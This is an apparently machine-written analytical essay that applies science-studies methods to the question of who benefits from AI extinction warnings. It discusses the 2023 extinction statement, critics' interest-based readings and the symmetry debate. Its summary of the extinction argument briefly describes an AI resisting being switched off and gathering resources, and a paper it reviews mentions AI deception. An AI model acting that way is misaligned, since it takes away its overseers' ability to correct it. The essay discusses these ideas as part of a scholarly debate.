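# Science and technology studies methods for analysing who benefits from AI extinction warnings

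## What it means to ask who benefits from AI extinction warnings

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Scientists, company executives and politicians have all issued such warnings. Many critics in AI ethics have responded by asking who issues them, what those people stand to gain, and how the warnings affect politics, markets and research. The critics take many of their tools from science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific and historical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. These tools differ in the evidence they need and in what they can establish, but using any of them raises the disputed question of whether a finding about the speakers can count against what they say.

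### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

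The organisers stated their aims openly. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explain that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped that a one-sentence statement would open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern. In the announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, they also hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

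Three questions about this sentence are easily confused: whether it is true, why the signatories signed it, and what effects it has. Whether it is true depends on how future machines would behave and, because of the word "priority", on how that danger ranks against others. Why they signed depends on their beliefs, careers and employers. Its effects depend on how investors, legislators and research funders react to it, whatever the signatories intended.

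Who benefits from a warning, whether its signatories believe it, and whether it is true are separate questions, since an executive can profit from a correct warning and a sincere professor can be wrong. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, addressed all three in a 2023 Undark essay on the statement. He thought that most of the signatories, some of them his friends, were genuinely worried. He considered the risk low because he saw no obvious path from the machine learning models of the day to a system that could form hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. He also thought the warning suited the industry, because discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company less than repairing present harms and because "doomsaying is great marketing". Only his argument about the missing path bears on whether the statement is true, and it rested on what models could do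 in 2023. His point about cost fits the 2023 statement, which commits its signatories to nothing, better than it fits some later warnings. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported that Hinton and Bengio also signed a statement urging a ban on the development of superintelligence.

### The interest-based reading

Interest-based analysis means explaining or assessing a claim by what its makers or backers stand to gain from it. An analyst can use executives' interests to explain why they signed an extinction warning without judging whether the warning is right. Using those interests to assess the warning means treating the executives' gain as a reason to believe them less.

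In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna dismiss such figures as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", then criticise how people use them, calling the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while AI does daily harm to real people. Their examples include Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two Black residents of Detroit. Police arrested Williams, and later Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly matched their faces to footage of thefts.

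They propose hype as the mechanism, defining it as the aggrandizement of something that listeners must buy or invest in early or miss out on. They argue that both frightening and rosy stories create hype, because both make the technology's builders look powerful, "if not godlike". They therefore don't find it puzzling that some people build AI and also warn against it. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, quotes their view of the people who sign public statements about AI risk. They believe some signatories are genuinely concerned, but others are engaged in "a running of the con" to attract investment in their companies (Altman and Elon Musk are the examples) or funding for their research centres.

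Bender and Hanna's criticism applies even to speakers who are sincere. They concede that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing, but what matters to them is that it sells. They also criticise people who have nothing to sell. In May 2026, on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Hanna regretted that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, was going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space". Sanders has no AI company to promote, so a complaint about him has to rest on the effects of what he says.

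The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, argues mostly from effects. A chapter of its 2025 report deals with what it calls the mythology of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people across intellectual tasks in general. Under the heading "Who Benefits from AGI Discourse?" the institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing to the few firms that already control data and computing power, and that "existential risk arguments often have the same effect". It describes several routes:

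- Warnings portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which feeds the idea of an arms race with China and, with it, aggressive export controls.
- Attention to the danger encourages more people to adopt the technology and so strengthens the firms.
- Debate about policy shrinks to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

AI Now claims that warnings win the industry customers, but it cites no adoption figures. To support its claim that warnings encourage an arms race, it cites an article that argues against one. Alvin Wang Graylin, who co-wrote that article, signed the 2023 statement, so at least one signatory opposes the race that AI Now expects warnings to encourage.

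El Louadi (2025) puts the point more strongly in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, where he argues that the extinction thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. This is a version of the distraction charge, which both critics and defenders recognise.

A new warning in September 2026 drew the same suspicion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many observers took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks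 away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon answered the critics in an interview that The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes, saying that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Coxon was also arguing from interests, and his reply does not help Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

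### AI safety, AI ethics and the extinction argument

Most of the people who issue these warnings belong to, or draw on, a field called AI safety, and most of the critics above belong to AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, writes that safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while ethics researchers concentrate on the harms of present systems, such as bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and STS. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics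 researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective served. This may be why ethics researchers turn so readily to interest-based analysis.

The two fields overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from both and found considerable shared concern, for instance about transparency. Kasirzadeh herself signed the 2023 statement.

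The statement gives no reasons. The reasons make up the extinction argument, and Häggström sets out a compact version of it:

1. People can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the cognitive abilities relevant to taking over the world.
2. They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that the machine's goals align with human values, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

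Anyone who accepts all this, and expects developers to keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, has to accept some risk of catastrophe. Two further theses support the third premise. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off.

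Critics doubt each step. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case at length, finds that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

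### Seven methods

STS scholars study laboratories, controversies and inventions as the work of people who need money, allies and credibility. They seldom test whether a theory is right, and instead trace how it came to be accepted or failed to be. Several recent works apply this approach to AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) draws on STS to argue that common stories about AI shape what people can negotiate about it, with material consequences for politics and research. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) studies how stories about AI risk constrain governments, and compares proponents of existential risk with other groups. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) counts STS among the roots of both AI safety and AI ethics.

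Seven methods matter most for extinction warnings.

- Analysts who follow the symmetry principle explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.
- Sociologists of expectations trace how statements about a technology's future lead people to act now.
- Hype researchers examine exaggerated claims that attract attention, money or policy support.
- Students of performativity look for cases in which a statement or model changes the thing it describes.
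- Securitization theorists examine how speakers present an issue as an existential threat, and how audiences come to accept exceptional measures against it.
- Students of boundary-work watch experts draw the line between their own field and others so as to gain authority or resources.
- Agnotologists study how people produce and maintain ignorance.

Some of these concepts come from outside STS. Securitization comes from security studies, and agnotology from historians' work on ignorance. Boundary-work began in the sociology of science and has long been part of STS.

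It is easy to find someone who benefits from an AI extinction warning. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype "always benefits some actors while harming others". But correct warnings also benefit someone, as when an accurate hurricane forecast increases plywood sales, so showing that someone gains from a warning is not enough to establish that it is hype.

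### The objection from the safety side

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Questions about executives' schemes, they write, "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". The danger may be real whether or not talking about it is profitable. They accept that some cynicism about executives is justified. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he left that threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023. The omission would be odd if he were using fear as marketing, although he signed the statement that same year. They add that they and others, with no corporate stake in the race, were warning against it before these companies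 existed. Bender and Hanna would reply that research centres also need funding.

Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain which part of the argument fails. He then offers psychological explanations for their attitude, including habit and political leanings. This is close to how those ethicists treat the signatories.

The critics do challenge some of the premises behind extinction warnings. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, credits them with only two objections to the danger of rogue AI, that so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence and that intelligence has no agreed definition. But a passage quoted in the review contains a third, that there is no solid evidence that AI research is on a path to its supposed destination. AI Now cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling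 up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These objections about capability are dated, because Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024 and the survey appeared in March 2025, before the leaps in autonomy, hacking skill and AI research that Axios describes. The weaker these objections become, the more the critics' case depends on their argument about interests.

The critics have one reply that does not depend on what machines can do. The 2023 statement is a single assertion and a list of names, so a reader who believes it because of who signed it has reason to care what the signatories stand to gain. Facts about their interests would at most be undercutting evidence, which removes a reason for believing a claim, rather than rebutting evidence, which shows the claim to be false. It is much less clear whether these facts should also sway a reader who has worked through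 the premises without relying on the signatories.

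## The symmetry principle and explanations by social interest

Sociologists traced scientists' beliefs to their interests decades before anyone did the same with the heads of AI companies. David Bloor, of the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, published the most influential rules for doing so in 1976 as the "Strong Programme" in the sociology of knowledge. He wrote chiefly about science and mathematics, but the rules apply to any belief, including the belief that AI could end humanity and the belief that it could not.

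### The four tenets

Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, sets out Bloor's four tenets, partly in the original wording.

1. Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions that bring a belief about. Bloor added that causes "apart from social ones" will also play a part. So the sociologist may not stop at praising or condemning a belief, or assume that society did all the work.
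2. Impartiality: true beliefs need explaining as much as false ones, and rational beliefs as much as irrational ones. The sociologist may not wave a belief through because it is correct.
3. Symmetry: the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. The sociologist may not credit the true ones to evidence and blame the false ones on interests.
4. Reflexivity: the same treatment applies to sociology. Sociologists may not exempt themselves.

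Impartiality and symmetry are different requirements. A historian who attributed correct theories to good experiments and mistaken ones to ambition would be impartial, because she explained both, but not symmetrical, because she explained them by different kinds of causes.

That historian would be following the practice Bloor wanted to replace. In *Here and Everywhere*, Shapin (1995) recalls that until about 1970 almost everyone accepted a sociology of scientific error and of scientific institutions, but denied that genuine scientific knowledge could have one. The philosopher Larry Laudan defended the older rule in 1977, a year after Bloor's book, arguing that sociologists may step in only where a belief "cannot be explained in terms of" its rational merits. A historian following this rule would explain the acceptance of oxygen by experiments, and look for vested interests only among the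 chemists who kept believing in phlogiston. Finding a social cause for a belief therefore discredits it. Shapin traces this attitude to Greek philosophy, which held that knowledge was genuine to the extent that it stood apart from practical and political life. Bloor thought that true beliefs also have social causes, and if he is right, finding such a cause does not by itself show that a belief is false.

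Critics often took Bloor to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. When Briatte asked him where this reading came from, in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he called it a "fantasy construction". He said he was recommending equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some are true and others false. He also rejected the idea that evidence does not count when scientists draw conclusions. In *Sociology of knowledge* (1998), Bloor describes reasoning and sense experience as necessary for scientific knowledge but not sufficient, because it also depends on conventions and institutions.

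Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, held that sociologists should treat the natural world as though it did not affect what scientists perceive. His best-known case began in 1969, when the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves. Other physicists tried and failed to replicate the result, and by 1975 they had agreed that Weber was wrong. Collins pointed out that nobody could tell a good detector from a bad one without already knowing whether detectable waves were arriving. He concluded that physicists had escaped this circle partly by judging each other's honesty, reputation and even nationality. Allan Franklin, who studies the history of physics experiments, replied that they had better reasons. Some had used Weber's own method of processing the signal and still found nothing, and Weber had admitted an error in his data analysis. Collins answered that he had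 never called the physicists unreasonable, and that reasonableness is itself a social category.

The exchange shows a difficulty with the word "types" in the symmetry principle. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, grants that societies make their own standards of good reasoning, but doubts that following such a standard is the same type of cause as holding a grudge or taking a mind-altering drug. If it is, the principle permits almost any explanation, and if it isn't, the principle rules out the obvious explanation that someone believes a thing because she checked it. Freedman would drop the principle and have analysts distinguish causes more finely. A smaller change would be to accept checking as a cause, provided that the analyst looks for it on both sides of a dispute.

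### Pearson, Yule and the smallpox tables

The sociologist Stephen Cole complained in 1992 that the field had not produced one case study in which social processes shaped the content of a science. Donald MacKenzie, an Edinburgh sociologist, had already claimed to have one. In a 1978 article and his book *Statistics in Britain* (1981), he examined a quarrel between Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, and Pearson's former student George Udny Yule over how to measure the association between two yes-or-no characteristics.

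Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, used smallpox as his illustration. These are the figures for the Leicester epidemic of 1892–93:

| | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 197 | 2 | 199 |
| Unvaccinated | 139 | 19 | 158 |

Vaccinated patients plainly did better, but how strong is the link? Yule had proposed a coefficient he called Q. Label the four cells *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and then

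Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*).

For Leicester that gives (3,743 − 278) / (3,743 + 278), or 0.86. Q is zero when vaccination makes no difference and 1 when *b* or *c* is zero, for instance when no vaccinated patient dies.

Pearson's answer, from 1900, later became known as the tetrachoric correlation coefficient. He assumed that a continuous quantity lies behind each yes-or-no characteristic, with a degree of immunity behind vaccination and the severity of the attack behind recovery or death. He also assumed that the two hidden quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. In Leicester 55.7 percent of the patients were vaccinated and 94.1 percent recovered, and these shares fix a cut-off on each hidden scale. If vaccination and recovery were unrelated, 52.5 percent of patients would have been vaccinated and have recovered, but the actual figure was 55.2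 percent. Pearson's coefficient is the correlation the bell curve must have to put 55.2 percent of patients above both cut-offs, which here is 0.61.

Yule thought the hidden quantities were fictions. He wrote that the unvaccinated are "all equally non-vaccinated" and that people who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in 1913 in almost 200 pages, asking, "Does Mr Yule look upon death as the addition of one unit to recovery?" (quoted in Ekström, 2011, *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*).

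Social interests can explain a choice only if the evidence did not settle it, and Yule gave a good demonstration that the data alone could not settle this one. He applied three simple measures of association to each of three sets of smallpox records.

| | Gap in recovery rate, vaccinated minus unvaccinated | Gap in share vaccinated, recoveries minus deaths | Excess of vaccinated recoveries over chance, as a share of all patients |
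|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.448 | 0.512 | 0.046 |
| Leicester | 0.110 | 0.491 | 0.027 |
| Homerton and Fulham | 0.358 | 0.466 | 0.062 |

Each measure ranks the three places in a different order. Yule concluded that any coefficient meeting a few basic conditions was legitimate, and that statisticians had to choose on grounds such as simplicity and clear meaning. He also had a technical argument for Q. If a hospital tries a new remedy on a few patients and later on most of them, and the death rates of the treated and the untreated stay the same, Q stays the same as well. Yule thought that a coefficient that rose and then fell in such a case would puzzle a sensible person.

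Statisticians have not found a decisive argument since. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, list five properties that a proper measure should have, and they count both Q and Pearson's coefficient as proper. They reject the phi coefficient, which Yule also discussed and which gives only 0.23 for Leicester. Ekström, by contrast, proves that once the row and column totals are fixed, phi and Pearson's coefficient determine each other, so that choosing between them is "in principle a matter of preference only". But the totals were not fixed in the comparisons Pearson cared about most, so the choice could matter there.

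MacKenzie then brought in eugenics, the movement to improve a population by influencing who has children. Pearson was a committed eugenicist, and his programme needed evidence that heredity governs mental ability as strongly as it governs the body. For height, he could measure relatives in inches and compute an ordinary correlation. For intelligence, he had only teachers' rough classifications of pupils. His coefficient turned these into a number on the same scale as the correlation for height. In a 1903 lecture he reported values of about 0.5 for brothers and sisters on both physical and mental traits, and concluded that heredity was equally strong in each. Yule's Q could not have supported that comparison, because a Q of 0.5 is not equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Yule had no eugenic programme and did not need a single scale for all kinds of data.

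MacKenzie inferred the link from this fit between the coefficient and the task. He also argued that eugenics suited the professional middle class, whose standing rested on mental ability and training. He therefore explained the formula by a research goal, the goal by a political movement, and the movement by the interests of a class.

The last link is the strongest, because Pearson introduced the coefficient in a series of papers on the theory of evolution, under a title about characters "not quantitatively measurable", and his examples included the heights of fathers and sons. The comparison with Yule also supports the explanation, since Yule had learnt statistics from Pearson and a difference in training cannot easily explain their quarrel. But two men are a small sample, and there are rival explanations. Ekström notes that the normal distribution was the only two-variable distribution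 anyone had worked out properly by then, and that Yule had seemed to question Pearson's claim to some of his ideas. Pearson also used the coefficient on diphtheria treatment and smallpox vaccination, which have no bearing on heredity.

Critics have disputed the earlier links. *Hereditary Genius*, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards's critical review of MacKenzie's book in the London Review of Books, quotes MacKenzie's thesis that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Edwards thought it empty to observe that upbringing shapes a person's intellectual motives. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* disputes that problems of eugenics led Pearson to his methods, and points out that he ran his biometric and eugenics laboratories separately, in different rooms. The case supports the claim that a research goal decided a choice the mathematics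 had left open, but gives much weaker support to the claim that social class did.

None of this makes Pearson's coefficient wrong. It has the properties that Pohle and colleagues ask for, and their search of Google Scholar in March 2024 found 9,030 results for it and 2,060 for Yule's Q. If Pearson drew wrong conclusions about intelligence from it, the likely cause is the assumption of a hidden bell curve, and a statistician would show that by examining the assumption. Yule did this in 1912 without mentioning anyone's politics.

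### Who decides what the interest was?

In 1981 Steve Woolgar, a sociologist of science, applied the method to the sociologists who used it, with MacKenzie's study as his main example. He observed that they treat scientific facts as things people construct, but treat interests as if they already existed in the archive, waiting to be found. Pearson was a eugenicist, but he was also a socialist, a philosopher of science, the head of a laboratory and a man with a temper. The analyst picks one of these, words it to fit the choice being explained, and presents it as the cause. Woolgar wanted sociologists to study how people, including sociologists, attribute interests to one another.

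Barry Barnes, who had founded the Strong Programme with Bloor, accepted that interests are theoretical constructs and saw no problem with this. Shapin reports that he was bemused that anyone could expect an account free of theory. Physicists also explain their observations by things they infer, and Barnes was content for sociologists to do the same. MacKenzie denied that he had treated interests as plain facts. He regarded an interest as something a historian infers from evidence, and may infer wrongly.

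Bloor replied to a regress argument in the afterword to the second edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991), under the ironic heading "The Ultimate Refutation of Interest Explanations". According to the argument, if an interest guides people only after they have interpreted what it requires of them, then that interpretation needs explaining, perhaps by a further interest, and so on without end. Bloor denied that people always interpret their interests first, because he thought an interest sometimes simply causes them to think in a certain way.

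That stops the regress but makes the practical problem worse, because people don't record interests they haven't noticed, so the analyst has to rely even more on inference. MacKenzie's study suggests some safeguards. He could document Pearson's eugenics independently of the dispute with Yule, explain why it favoured one coefficient over the other, and compare Pearson with Yule. Many claims about AI executives don't explain why the interest would favour one position over another. A wish for profit could lead an executive to warn of extinction, because the warning makes the product look powerful, or to keep quiet, because the warning invites regulation. The analyst has to say why it would lead to one rather than the other before using it to explain either.

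### Explaining disbelief as well

Interest-based accounts of AI extinction warnings usually start with the people who signed the 2023 statement. An impartial sociologist would also have to explain why others, such as Meta's leaders, Ryan Calo, and Bender and Hanna, read the statement and did not sign it, or never took the danger seriously. Their disbelief would need a causal explanation even if it is entirely correct.

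A symmetrical explanation would also need to use the same kinds of cause for those who warn of extinction and those who don't. A sociologist who explains Sam Altman's signature by OpenAI's place in the market has to ask what Meta stood to gain from its leaders not signing. If she suspects that safety researchers believe in the danger because donors pay them to study it, she has to find out who pays for research on bias and surveillance, and what would happen to that money if governments made preventing extinction their priority. Häggström, who suggests that habit and political leanings keep ethicists from taking the risk seriously, likewise has to look for habits and leanings among the worried. Only the kinds of cause have to match, so the sociologist may well find that money mattered a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

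Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun can be compared in much the same way as Pearson and Yule. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger. Ignorance of the technology cannot explain either position. A symmetrical study would record both that an employer's interest might help explain LeCun's position and that it explains Hinton's poorly, since he had just left Google and said that he wanted to speak freely.

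Bloor's causality tenet also allows argument and experience to count as causes of belief. One researcher may have started to worry after watching a model do something she had thought decades away, and another may have stayed calm because nobody had shown him a convincing route from chatbots to catastrophe. Under Collins's stricter rule, the sociologist would leave out what the models could do. That would be a serious loss, because AI capabilities have changed enormously since 2023. If people grew more worried over that time while their employers and shareholdings stayed the same, their interests could not explain the change.

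Pearson and Yule agreed on the data in their tables, and either could compute the other's coefficient, but the two sides of the extinction dispute do not agree on what counts as evidence. This matters because interests can help explain a position only where evidence and argument leave the question open. Someone who finds the extinction argument plainly sound, or plainly hopeless, will answer as Franklin answered Collins, that evidence and argument are enough to settle the matter. The sociologist therefore has to understand the extinction argument well enough to judge how much it settles.

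Iseda also argues that sociologists should ask what makes some communities unusually good at producing reliable results. A sociologist who found a country with very little crime would ask what made the difference, rather than insist that it was just like other countries. For extinction risk, that would mean comparing how AI safety and AI ethics each catch their own mistakes: who reviews the work, whether dissenters keep their jobs, and what happens to people whose predictions fail. Both fields contain people with something to gain, but a field with good checks can still reach sound conclusions.

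Reflexivity means applying the same analysis to sociologists. Scholars who study talk about technology gain readers and grants when they can show that such talk is powerful. A full account of why they find extinction warnings so consequential should include this incentive, but it does not refute their conclusions, just as Pearson's support for eugenics did not refute his coefficient.

### Three manifestos, four questions

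*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, goes part of the way towards such a study. It draws on the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through science and technology. The paper compares one text from each of three camps on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with extinction risk, represents people who warn of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where *The AI Con* co-author Alex Hanna is director of research, represents the critical scholars.

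| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless states halt or strictly limit development | Growth and abundance through technology | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Whoever controls the AI gains power briefly, then everyone loses; survival comes first | Builders and markets benefit everyone; regulators get in the way | Communities should share power, pay and authorship |
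| Role of science and technology | Great promise, but AI may take research out of human hands | The engine of material and moral progress | A political activity that answers to the people it affects |
| Room for human agency | A narrow window for global action | Free markets are the only road | Grassroots pressure can break the pattern |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each describes a future that will arrive by default and presents its own remedy as the only way to change course. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the choices governments consider. They find similar assumptions in policy, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in the 2023 US executive order, which treats scale alone as a sign of danger.

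The design is even-handed in that it treats critics of extinction warnings as a group with a story of their own and applies the same questions to them as to the people they criticise. However, the finding about determinism is less secure than it looks. DAIR explicitly rejects determinism, but Oldenburg and Papyshev call it deterministic because it expects technology to deepen inequality unless people resist. MIRI's forecast is also conditional. By this standard, nearly every warning would count as deterministic, yet a doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics is not a determinist in any troubling sense.

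By Bloor's tenets, the study describes the three texts symmetrically but does not yet explain them symmetrically, because it compares their contents without asking what caused anyone to believe them. The study acknowledges that it does not explain how the ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or something else. Because it uses one text for each camp, it also leaves out people like Calo, who doubts the danger on technical grounds and belongs to none of the three camps.

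Oldenburg and Papyshev's wording is less balanced than their study design. They describe the threats that worry MIRI as speculative and the harms that worry DAIR as observable, which prejudges part of the dispute. They also apply this division inconsistently, listing deception by AI models among the speculative threats when they discuss Britain and among the unpredictable problems of real systems when they discuss the United States.

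Oldenburg and Papyshev treat their own position least symmetrically. They recommend a pragmatic approach in which governments try out policies on a small scale, watch the results and adjust, but they never ask their four questions about it. These questions could be answered. The future it describes is one of steady improvement, its leading figures are policymakers who run pilot schemes and public forums, and it depends on people seeing AI's failures in time to learn from them. MIRI denies that they will. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss this objection, noting that nuclear regulators could learn from Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas a catastrophe of the kind MIRI describes would allow no second attempt. They leave open whether AI is like nuclear power in this way, although their recommendation requires it to be.

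## When the analyst of a controversy takes a side

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev question everyone's vision of the future except their own. In a 1985 paper, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch described a closely related habit among sociologists who explained social problems, and called it "ontological gerrymandering". Just as politicians gerrymander by drawing electoral boundaries so that their own party wins, these sociologists drew the boundary between claims they doubted and claims they took for granted wherever it suited their argument.

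### Moving the boundary of doubt

The sociologists whom Woolgar and Pawluch criticised wanted to show that social problems depend on how people define them. One standard example was marijuana:

1. Attitudes to marijuana changed over the years.
2. Marijuana itself stayed the same.
3. Something other than the drug must therefore explain the change, such as the interests of the groups who campaigned about it.

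The second step is a factual claim about marijuana. The sociologist asserts it without qualification, but treats everyone else's claims about marijuana as constructions that need a social explanation.

Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker*, discusses a second example, Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of child abuse. Pfohl assumed that adults had long beaten children at much the same rate, and asked why doctors began to speak of "child abuse" only around the 1950s. He argued that family physicians were too close to parents to raise the subject, while specialists such as paediatric radiologists were free to raise it and had a professional interest in doing so. Puddephatt objects that the radiologists also had X-rays, which showed lasting injuries that nobody could see before. The marijuana example has a similar weakness, because growers made the drug stronger. If the condition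 changed, or if people learned something new about it, evidence may explain part of what the sociologist attributes to interests.

An analyst who attributes the rise in AI extinction warnings to marketing takes the same second step, usually without saying so, by assuming that the technology itself gave people no new reason to worry.

Woolgar and Pawluch proposed no way to avoid this selectivity, and suspected that any argument about society might need some of it. Joel Best, another sociologist of social problems, agreed in 1993 that analysts have to assume some facts, if only to notice when a claim departs from them. In 2022, Woolgar described gerrymandering as unavoidable and recommended "strident agnosticism", a refusal to accept anyone's definition of a problem as final. Puddephatt would rather have sociologists admit that they make claims about the world and defend them. His advice is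 more useful than Woolgar's when a government has to decide whether to act on a warning. If everyone gerrymanders to some extent, showing that an analyst has done so does not refute the analysis, which should be judged on whether the analyst can give a good reason for drawing the boundary where it is.

### Real harms and risk "narratives"

Writers on AI often draw that boundary between present harms and extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the non-profit's own work as dealing with "real, current, and immediate challenges", but its title refers to long-term risks as narratives. The case is mild, because the organisation adds that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the sole focus. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further, calling the prospect of superintelligence a narrative that owes little to scientific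 consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power".

A sociologist could easily write the opposite history by tracing how algorithmic bias became a public issue through particular university departments, foundations and newspapers, calling the result "the present-harms narrative", and treating the growing power of AI systems as plain fact. Both histories might be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from either one which danger is real.

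Independent evidence can justify treating warnings about present harms differently from warnings about extinction, if it doesn't rest on the word of people who campaign about the harm. A wrongful arrest like that of Robert Williams in Detroit leaves police and court records, which a reader with no sympathy for AI ethics can check. No such record of an extinction would exist beforehand. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* appeals to this kind of evidence when it points to "rigorous studies" of present harms. It also argues directly against the extinction scenario, on the ground that a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits before it could go rogue.

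Records of wrongful arrests show that facial recognition does damage, but they have no bearing on what a far more capable system would do. Some premises of the extinction argument can also be tested now, such as whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A writer who applied one standard to both dangers would look for that evidence before calling either of them a narrative. If the argument about physical limits is sound, it counts against the extinction danger on its own. Calling that danger a "narrative" adds only a hint about the motives of those who believe in it.

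### Explaining environmental alarm

Scholars were studying the social causes of alarm before the AI debate began. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why so many Americans had come to fear pollution and nuclear power. They observed that people face more dangers than they can attend to, so every society has to select which ones to worry about. The Lele of Central Africa, whom Douglas had studied, suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they connected with wrongdoing.

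Douglas and Wildavsky thought that American environmental groups also selected their dangers, and that the way the groups organised themselves explained their choices. Members of a voluntary group of equals can leave whenever they like, so a vast, hidden and irreversible danger helps to keep them together, especially if large corporations and the government are to blame. Douglas and Wildavsky called such groups sectarian and placed them on the "border" of society. They placed hierarchies and markets at the "center" and thought these had their own organisational reasons to be complacent.

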